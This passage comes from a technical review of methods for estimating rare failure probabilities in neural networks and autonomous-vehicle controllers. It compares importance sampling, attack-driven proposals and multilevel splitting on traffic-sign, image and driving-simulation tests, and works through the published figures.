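The mean direction is also uninformative when failures lie symmetrically on both sides of the clean photograph. Suppose a classifier fails when the noise along u is above 4.75 or below −4.75, which again gives μ = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The mean of the failures is then the clean photograph, so the estimated direction is random. Gradients on the two sides point in opposite directions along the same line, so the failure-informed subspace would still contain u, and a proposal that is wide along u could cover both sides. With many failure regions in unrelated directions, the tester would need a mixture and would have to learn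 a mean and a few directions for each component.

### Proposals built from adversarial attacks

An *adversarial attack* looks for a small change to an input that makes the classifier fail. Attacks usually follow the gradient, so they can find in a few steps the failures that Deep IS looks for with a surrogate and integer programming.

If the boundary is flat, one gradient is enough to locate it. For an image with a score of −2.3 and a gradient of length 0.5 per unit of noise, the boundary is 2.3/0.5 = 4.6 units away in the direction of the gradient. If the boundary is curved, the tester moves to the predicted point, computes a new gradient there and corrects the prediction. The resulting point is the centre of a normal proposal with the same covariance as p.

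In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use attacks to guide importance sampling on MNIST (784 inputs) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs with 3,072 inputs). They report accurate estimates for a variety of models, and compare the method with cross-entropy sampling and with classical methods that approximate the boundary near its closest point. They acknowledge that the method depends on the attack being effective and can't handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that typically have about 150,000 inputs each.

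A successful attack can still provide a bad centre for the proposal. Many attacks limit the largest change to any one pixel, which leads them to change every pixel by the same amount, up or down. If the entries of u follow a bell curve, the direction of such an attack is about 37° from u, and it reaches the flat boundary at a distance of 5.8 units instead of 4.61. A proposal centred there would need more than twice as many draws as counting. The attack has to minimise the straight-line distance rather than the largest pixel change.

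Even then, the attack may stop at a failure that isn't the nearest, or find only one of many failure regions. Repeating it from different starting points, and once for every wrong class, would help but wouldn't prove that every region had been found. The search in Deep IS can prove this, at least for its surrogate.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that any method of red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, can serve as an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights. An attack that returns a single image has no probability density, so the tester can't compute a weight from it alone. Adding normally distributed noise to the image provides a density.

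### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues reject the cross-entropy method for neural networks because importance sampling is "well known to scale poorly". That is right for a full covariance and too pessimistic for a proposal that only shifts the mean in a good direction. Their alternative, *adaptive multilevel splitting*, uses no proposal distribution in this sense and therefore no weights. It writes the rare event as a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities:

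μ = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L₍K−1₎).

The thresholds L₁, L₂, … rise towards 0, where failure begins. For the flat boundary at 4.61, with each threshold chosen so that 10% of the samples pass it, the calculation is:

| Stage | Noise along u at the threshold | Share that passes | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
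| 4 | 3.72 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 4.26 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 4.61 (failure) | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The tester starts with N noisy images from p and keeps the 10% with the highest scores. The lowest score kept becomes the threshold. The tester then copies the kept images at random until there are N again, and moves each copy by M small random steps. The tester rejects any step that takes an image below the threshold, and a further acceptance rule keeps the images distributed as p restricted to scores above it. After enough steps the copies are nearly independent, and the next stage begins.

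If the copies were fully independent, the relative variance in this example would be 49/N, so about 4,900 images per stage would give a 10% relative error. Most of the computation is in the steps, since each one runs the classifier. With M = 250, five rounds of copying take about 6 million runs, compared with 50 million for counting. At 10,000 images per second, the 6 million runs take ten minutes for one photograph, or about seven hours for 43 photographs in turn. If M has to be 1,000, the method takes about half as many runs as counting.

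The advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in μ adds only one stage. By the same reasoning, estimating μ = 10⁻¹² would take about 30 million runs with M = 250, while counting would need 100 trillion.

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already established which of 500 safety properties the network could violate. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that had one, while naive Monte Carlo missed eight of them with ten billion samples. For properties with a violation probability above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, where naive Monte Carlo was accurate, the two methods agreed closely.

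They then tested image classifiers with uniform noise on every pixel. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and compared the estimates with those from five billion naive samples. At μ = 2 × 10⁻⁸, that many samples contain about 100 failures, so much smaller values can't be checked to within 10%. The estimates matched wherever naive sampling was practical. On MNIST, M = 250 gave acceptable accuracy and M = 1,000 high accuracy, while CIFAR-10 needed more steps. They also tested a network with about two million parameters on CIFAR-100, using only 300 images per stage. The results agreed with five million naive samples, which are enough to check probabilities only down to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with the same precision.

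These results are encouraging for traffic signs, because an image of 1,024 pixels falls between MNIST and CIFAR-10 images in size, but they cover only a few networks and photographs.

### When splitting goes wrong

With too few steps, the copies stay close to the survivors they came from, so each stage builds on a poor sample. Webb and colleagues note that the method is unbiased only with perfect sampling at every stage and a score that varies continuously. They also found that keeping too large a share of the samples introduced bias, and chose to keep 10%.

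Missing a region is harder to notice. Suppose N is 300, so 30 images survive the first stage, and 1 in 100 of the images beyond the threshold lies on the way to the main failure region. The chance that no survivor lies there is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If none does, the later stages refine the estimate for the wrong region, unless a random step happens to cross toward the main one. Breitung's example shows the same problem with subset simulation, essentially the engineering name for multilevel splitting, which followed the farther of two failure regions.

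If the classifier has no failures, the thresholds keep rising and the method never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report zero. In one MNIST experiment they set this minimum to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A result near that value can be useful for ranking two networks, but it is too small to check by counting failures.

### Splitting with gradients

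Random steps in a thousand dimensions mostly go in useless directions, so Tit and colleagues use the gradient to choose better ones. They replace the hard thresholds with a penalty that shrinks as an image approaches failure, and make the penalty stricter from stage to stage. The estimate is a product of averages of this penalty. It is unbiased, but they warn that a typical run tends to give an estimate that is too low.

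On a linear test function with a known answer, the gradient version and two versions with random steps had fairly similar errors at μ = 10⁻⁶ once the number of runs was large. At 10⁻¹², the gradient version was clearly better. On MNIST, with a reference value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, Webb and colleagues' method needed at least 500 steps per stage to reach the same average as the gradient method with ten. With fewer steps, its estimates were far too low.

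The differences were larger on ImageNet. For MobileNetV2, a network with about 3.4 million parameters, the reference failure probability was 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹, and both methods with random steps underestimated it. For the larger ResNet18, the reference was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, and Webb and colleagues' method returned zero even with many steps and samples.

However, the reference values for images come from long runs of the gradient method itself. If the method misses a failure region, the reference may miss it too, in which case the comparison can't reveal the error. The easier MNIST case had a reference value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Counting failures over about 600 million runs could check that value to within 10%, and Webb and colleagues had already used more than eight times as many runs for a single reference value.

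The gradient method also needs a differentiable network and a setting that Tit and colleagues tune by hand for each architecture. Its guarantees hold only in the limit of a large sample. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, had earlier obtained guarantees for finite samples by using a version of splitting to test only whether μ is below a critical level. This test is enough to pass or fail a network, but it doesn't rank two networks that both pass.

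### The methods side by side

Arief and colleagues ran Deep IS on traffic signs. The experiments described above for the other methods used digits, general photographs, a collision predictor or mathematical test functions. A dash in the table marks a missing value.

| Method | Access required | Inputs in the tests | Rarest μ checked against naive sampling | Known failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
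| Deep IS (Arief and colleagues) | Pass-or-fail labels | 1,024 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | The surrogate misses a region |
| Cross-entropy, full covariance | Score | 10 to 334 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, without convergence | A few large weights ruin the covariance |
| Cross-entropy, mean direction | Score | 100 and 334 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | Failures on opposite sides cancel |
| Cross-entropy, failure-informed subspace | Score and gradient | 334 | – | Needs a useful gradient and few relevant directions |
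| Attack-driven sampling (Tit and Furon) | Whatever the attack needs, usually gradients | 784 and 3,072 | – | The attack fails; ImageNet is too large |
| Multilevel splitting (Webb and colleagues) | Score | 6 to 3,072 | About 3 × 10⁻⁷ with 6 inputs; 2 × 10⁻⁸ at best on images | Too few steps give estimates that are too low, or zero |
| Splitting with gradients (Tit and colleagues) | Score and gradient | 784 to about 150,000 | None on images; exact answer known at 10⁻¹² for a linear function | The reference may share the method's blind spots |

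## How testing a driving controller differs

Engineers used importance sampling to test driving controllers, the software that steers and brakes a vehicle, several years before Arief and colleagues applied it to traffic signs. The tester describes a traffic situation with a few random variables, such as the gap to another car, the relative speed and the timing of a manoeuvre, and fits their distribution p to recorded traffic. For each draw, a simulator runs the situation for a few seconds and records whether the vehicle crashes. The failure probability μ is the chance of a crash per situation.

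### A lane change described by three variables

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) simulated a car cutting in ahead of an automated vehicle. They described each cut-in by the other car's speed, the gap, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. They used roughly 174,000 lane changes with a shrinking gap, out of 403,581 recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The automated vehicle was a computer model with adaptive cruise control and with emergency braking based on that of a 2011 Volvo V60.

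The proposal left the speed distribution unchanged and made short gaps and short times to collision more common, by amounts set using the cross-entropy method. To estimate how often the vehicle came dangerously close to the other car (a "conflict"), importance sampling needed 364 simulated lane changes, while counting needed about 5,900, or 16 times as many, for the same precision.

The paper's headline acceleration is far larger, between 2,000 and 20,000, because Zhao and colleagues measured it in miles. On the road, a lane change with a shrinking gap occurred once every 7.64 miles, while a simulated one covered about 70 metres on average. Skipping the uneventful driving therefore cuts the distance by a factor of about 170, even without importance sampling. For crashes, they report an acceleration of 11,700. If a crash simulation covers about the same distance as a conflict simulation, importance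 sampling accounts for the remaining factor of about 70.

The result converts directly into a crash rate because the lane-change frequency is known. The reported figures work out to one crash per 1.1 million miles, or about 7 per million lane changes. The traffic-sign result cannot be converted this way because nobody has measured how often a vehicle encounters noise of a given σ.

### The cut-in-and-tailgate experiment

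Arief and colleagues also tested Deep IS on a simple driving controller. One car cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle while another follows close behind, so braking hard for the first risks a collision with the second. Each simulation has 15 steps of 0.6 seconds, or 9 seconds in total, and a failure is a crash with either car. They estimated μ at about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and report these sample sizes for a relative error of 20%:

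| Method | Draws | Published acceleration | Acceleration with the corrected naive size | Degree of conservativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 431,210 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep IS | 178,832 | 2.41 | 7 | 1.01 |
| Deep-PrAE | 32,044 | 13.46 | 39 | 5.33 |
| Iterative Robust Deep IS | 40,231 | 10.72 | 31 | 2.49 |

As in the traffic-sign experiment, the naive sample size, 431,210 draws, is too small. At μ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, it would produce about nine crashes and a relative error of 34%. A relative error of 20% requires 25 crashes, which takes about 1.25 million draws. The fourth column is therefore calculated from 1.25 million draws, with the other sample sizes assumed to be correct.

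The two upper-bound methods again look better than they are, because they estimate a larger probability. Estimating Deep-PrAE's value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ by counting crashes would take about 230,000 draws, so Deep-PrAE's real advantage over counting is a factor of about 7, the same as for Deep IS.

The reference value comes from one million naive draws, which would contain about 20 crashes and have a relative error of 22%. Even if both methods worked perfectly, the Deep IS estimate would fall within 1% of such a reference only about once in 40 attempts. Arief and colleagues also report inconsistent figures for one of the upper bounds. They give the iterative estimate as 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, more than three times the reference, but list its degree of conservativeness as 2.49.

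Deep IS was less efficient on the driving controller than the lower acceleration rate alone suggests. With a flat failure boundary and a well-placed centre, about 120 draws would give a relative error of 20%. Deep IS needed 1,500 times as many, compared with 800 times for the traffic signs at σ = 0.2.

### Many variables but few directions

In the driving experiment, Arief and colleagues describe each surrounding car at each step by its distance and relative velocity, both along and across the road. These four numbers, for two cars over 15 steps, make 4 × 2 × 15 = 120 variables. They call the experiment low-dimensional. It has fewer variables than the images, which have 1,024, but far more than the lane-change study, which has three.

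Many of the 120 variables are redundant. A car's distance follows from its starting distance and its velocities, so about 64 numbers would describe the same motion, with one starting distance and 15 velocities for each car in each direction. The relative distances also depend on what the tested vehicle does. If the tester drew all these distances in advance, the vehicle's braking couldn't change them, so the random inputs must really be the movements of the other cars.

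A simple case shows how few directions may matter. Suppose a car drives 50 metres ahead of another at the same speed, and its acceleration in each of the 15 steps is an independent normal number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s². The car behind doesn't react. The distance that the front car loses by the end of the run is a weighted sum of its 15 decelerations, with weights

0.36 × (14.5, 13.5, …, 0.5).

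Early braking counts most because the lower speed lasts longer. The lost distance has a standard deviation of 12.1 metres, so the chance of losing at least 50 metres is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, close to μ in the experiment. The failure boundary is flat, and its direction follows from elementary physics. The most probable failure is also easy to interpret. The front car brakes at 1.8 m/s² in the first step and then gradually eases off.

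Testing a driving controller differs from testing a traffic-sign classifier partly in structure rather than in dimension. Shortening the steps from 0.6 to 0.06 seconds would give the cut-in-and-tailgate scenario 1,200 variables, more than the traffic-sign images have, without changing the traffic. In the simple case, a single direction could still determine the outcome. Images can also have a single important direction, but a tester has to learn it from the classifier because it can't be derived from physics.

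A vehicle that reacts makes the failure set more complicated. In their 2020 paper, Arief and colleagues tested a car-following controller for 60 seconds while the car ahead chose a new random action every four seconds, which gives 15 variables. The search found 42 dominating points for one version of this problem, compared with far more than 100 for the traffic signs. In the lane-change study, the cross-entropy method shifted the proposal's gap for conflicts and its time to collision for crashes, leaving the other variable almost unchanged in each case.

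Driving variables also depend on each other over time, because a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking half a second later. In the example above, suppose neighbouring accelerations have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. Each acceleration keeps its original distribution, but the chance of losing 50 metres rises from 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ to about 0.5%, roughly 300 times higher. Failure probabilities under pixel noise are just as sensitive to correlation, but in driving the tester can measure it from recorded trips.

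### Monotonicity and data

Deep-PrAE's upper bound is guaranteed only if the failure set is monotone, meaning that making a failing input more extreme never makes it safe. This is more plausible for traffic than for pixels, because a smaller gap or a faster approach usually makes a cut-in more dangerous, though not always. Emergency braking switches on only when the time to collision falls below a threshold, so a vehicle might brake hard enough to avoid a collision in an aggressive cut-in but respond too weakly to a slightly milder one. In the cut-in-and-tailgate scenario, early braking by the front car could also make the automated vehicle slow down in time for a second, harder braking. Both upper bounds exceeded the reference value, but that alone doesn't prove the failure set is monotone.

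The tester of a driving controller has a better starting point for p, because hundreds of thousands of recorded lane changes can determine three distributions fairly well, though their tails remain uncertain. Zhao and colleagues found that an exponential and a Pareto distribution fitted the inverse time to collision almost equally well, with a difference of 0.23% in the criterion they used, and chose the exponential for simplicity. If a crash required an inverse time to collision 12 times its mean, for example, the probability of reaching that value would be 6 × 10⁻⁶ under an exponential distribution and 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 34 times as high, under a mildly heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with the same mean.

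The fitted distribution for the gap is Pareto, but the proposal is exponential, and its tail falls off much faster. Cut-ins at extremely short gaps therefore rarely appear in the sample, and they get very large weights when they do. The model excludes gaps below 0.1 metres, which keeps the variance finite but not necessarily small.

Fitting p is harder for more complex traffic. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) argues that rare-event tests often use simplified traffic models or coarse latent variables, which can make the simulation less realistic. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of dangerous scenarios without weighting them by probability. This removes the need for large-scale traffic data, but the result is not a crash rate, because a scenario that happens daily counts as much as one that almost never happens.

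### Safety scores and the cost of a run

A driving simulator naturally produces a continuous score, such as the smallest distance or the shortest time to collision during a run. This score serves the same purpose as an image classifier's margin score. Deep IS uses neither score.

The score has to match the danger the tester cares about. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, in their 2018 study described below, measured the time to collision from the centre of the tested car, so their search favoured sideswipes, in which the other car gets closer to the centre than in a front or rear collision.

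The largest practical difference is the time each run takes. In the car-following test, Arief and colleagues report about 400 seconds for 1,000 runs, or 0.4 seconds each. A recent test of a commercial truck, also described below, took about 47 seconds per run. The table shows how long the sample sizes for μ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a relative error of 20% would take at these speeds, one run at a time. For the image classifier, it uses the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 images per second.

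| System | Time per run | Counting, 1.25 million runs | Deep IS, 178,832 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.1 milliseconds | 2 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Car-following simulation | 0.4 seconds | 6 days | 20 hours |
| Commercial truck simulation | 47 seconds | 1.9 years | 98 days |

Even with Deep IS, the truck test would take months on one machine. A 72-hour search for dominating points would be a small part of that time, and a better proposal would save much more time than in the image test. Deep-PrAE has a particular advantage with slow simulators because its final draws need no simulation.

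### A perception network inside the tested system

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested perception and control together. In their simulator, a car drives along a two-kilometre stretch of highway among five others. The simulator renders the car's camera view, and a neural network turns this image and laser scanner data into driving commands. They also tested a simpler controller without a camera.

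The random variables describe the traffic rather than pixels. They include each vehicle's starting position, direction and speed, along with 404 parameters of the neural network that drives the surrounding cars. That network learned to imitate human drivers from recorded highway traffic, and changing its parameters changes how the surrounding cars behave. The variables listed here add up to about 430, although O'Kelly and colleagues report about 500.

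As with the physical parameters discussed for traffic signs, the importance weight doesn't depend on the pixels, and the test covers only images the simulator can render. A perception mistake counts as a failure only if it leads to danger on the road.

O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method and limited how far the proposal could move. For the 404 network parameters, the proposal could shift each mean by at most 0.01 and had to keep the original covariance. These constraints avoid the errors in width that ruin proposals with many variables, but also limit how often the proposal can produce failures.

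They report 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as with naive sampling. The gain in precision was smaller in some cases. For the controller without a camera, they estimated the probability that the time to collision falls below 0.14 seconds:

| Method | Final runs | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 100,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cross-entropy method | 100,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
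| Naive Monte Carlo | 1.3 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Learning the proposal took another 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. If the tester had used all 600,000 runs for counting, the standard error would have been about 0.45 × 10⁻⁵, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. Importance sampling was therefore not worthwhile for this single estimate.

The cross-entropy method did better with the camera-based controller, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower. O'Kelly and colleagues used only 20,000 runs for learning and 50,000 for the final estimate. At the strictest threshold, they estimated a probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Naive simulation would need about 2.5 times as many runs as the two stages combined to reach the same precision. At the loosest threshold, where dangerous events were about eight times as common, 50,000 naive runs gave a smaller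 standard error than the cross-entropy method.

### Changing how other drivers behave

In more recent work, testers change the behaviour of surrounding vehicles during the run. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) introduces a two-part independent safety assessment. The first part tests the vehicle in controlled scenarios, and the second places it in realistic simulated traffic to measure how often dangerous events happen. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes the importance sampling used in the second part.

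At each moment, a model fitted to traffic data gives the probability of every action that a nearby driver might take. The method multiplies this probability by the estimated chance that the action leads to a crash to get the action's criticality. For example, a sudden cut-in with a probability of 0.1% and a 20% chance of a crash has a criticality of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Ordinary braking with a probability of 10% and a 0.01% chance of a crash has a criticality of 10⁻⁵, twenty times lower.

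If the crash chances were exact, choosing actions in proportion to their criticality would give the ideal proposal. In practice, the crash chances come from a model of human driving that stands in for the tested vehicle. An automated vehicle may fail in situations that human drivers handle easily, such as when its sensors misread an unusual object. The proposal would then rarely produce those situations, and the estimate could miss them, just as Deep IS misses a region its surrogate hasn't learned.

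The weight of a complete run depends on every altered action. If each change multiplied the average squared weight by 1.05, changing 150 successive actions would multiply it by about 1,500. It is therefore safer to alter actions only at the few moments that decide whether a crash happens.

### Finding collisions in a commercial truck

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their test, another vehicle cuts in ahead while random errors disturb the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At a distance of 50 metres, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres. Warner and colleagues based the error distribution p on the upper limit allowed for sensor error, not on measured errors, so a crash probability under p would describe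 a truck whose sensors only just meet their specification.

In 2,000 naive runs, which took over 26 hours, the truck never crashed. This is compatible with any crash probability up to about 0.15%. They then tried two search methods:

- Adaptive stress testing trains a program to choose errors that cause a crash, with a reward for choosing likely errors. The truck crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs.
- Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far. It produced nine crashes in 300 runs, or about 3%.

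The second method's lower crash rate is not necessarily a disadvantage, because its crashes were more probable under p. They had an average log-probability of about −1,490, similar to that of naive runs, compared with about −2,870 for crashes under stress testing. Stress testing usually made the truck crash through errors that p would practically never produce, like the failures drawn from N(9,1) in the one-dimensional example.

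Warner and colleagues report the collisions they found but no crash probability, although their paper's title mentions importance sampling. To estimate one, they would need the probability density of each generated error sequence and a proposal distribution that covers the likely failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes measuring this coverage by comparing generated failures with the true failure distribution. But if a system never fails in 2,000 naive runs, the tester has no true failures to compare with.

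The collisions are still useful to the developer. Four of the nine crashes from the diffusion model were unavoidable by the time the danger became clear, because even full braking wouldn't have stopped the truck in time. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

### Why an image error rate is not a crash rate

Even if the noise model were perfect, the estimate of 2 misread images in a million would be of little use for predicting how often a vehicle using MicronNet would crash.

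The error rate per sign depends on how errors cluster across frames and how the vehicle combines its readings. With 60 images of a sign, if errors are independent and one is enough to mislead the vehicle, the chance of it being misled is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. If errors always affect all the images together, the chance is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If errors are independent and the vehicle takes a majority vote, the chance is practically zero.

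The vehicle may also have a map that contains the correct sign. The planner may respond to a wrong speed limit by slowing down, which is usually harmless, or may stop for a pedestrian regardless of the sign. If the vehicle drives through a stop sign, it will crash only if another road user is in the way. The severity of a crash depends on the speeds involved, so Zhao and colleagues gave each simulated crash a probability of moderate to fatal injury that rises with the difference in speed.

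A tester can't multiply average probabilities for these steps, because the steps may fail together. At a roadworks site, for instance, a temporary sign may be dirty and missing from the map, and the lanes may be unusually narrow.

### Simulating perception errors without images

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, connect perception errors to crashes with a *perception error model*. This is a small network that predicts how likely a detector is to miss an obstacle in a given situation. Their method has four steps:

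1. Run the real detector on real photographs and record which obstacles it finds.
2. Train the error model to predict these results from descriptive variables, such as the obstacle's type and position and how much of it is hidden.
3. Simulate the drive without rendering any images. At each step, the error model gives the probability of a detection, and a random draw decides whether the vehicle sees the obstacle.
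4. Learn a proposal that makes misses more common at critical moments, and weight each run by the product of the probability ratios at all its steps.

They tested an automated braking system that follows another car at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind it. The front car brakes abruptly, and the system must detect it in time to stop. A run has 100 steps, but the learned proposal depends on only one variable, the distance between the cars. Innes and Ramamoorthy compared it with counting and with a simple hand-made proposal, apparently one that misses the obstacle half the time:

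| Method | Crashes | Estimate of μ |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Hand-made proposal | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Hand-made proposal | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned proposal | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The figures are averages over ten repetitions. With the same number of runs, the hand-made proposal caused more crashes than the learned one, but its estimate was about 33 orders of magnitude lower. Its standard error was only 18%, so a tester who saw only that figure would have trusted the result. The learned proposal's estimate has a standard error of 76% and no reference value to check it against, so even its order of magnitude is uncertain.

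Such tiny probabilities depend heavily on how errors persist from frame to frame. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is 99% accurate and has to miss 20 frames in a row to cause a crash. If errors are independent, the probability of this is 10⁻⁴⁰. If low sun gives the detector a 50% chance of missing each frame in one approach out of 1,000, the probability rises to about 10⁻⁹, which is 31 orders of magnitude higher. An error model can represent this effect only if its variables include the sun, and Innes and Ramamoorthy's model didn't. They acknowledge that weather, time of day and reflections also affect detection.

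The same approach could work for traffic signs. A tester would train an error model on MicronNet's mistakes in real video, using variables such as distance, blur, lighting and sign type, and then simulate how the vehicle responds to each reading. Unlike the noise experiment, this test would include the network's ordinary mistakes.
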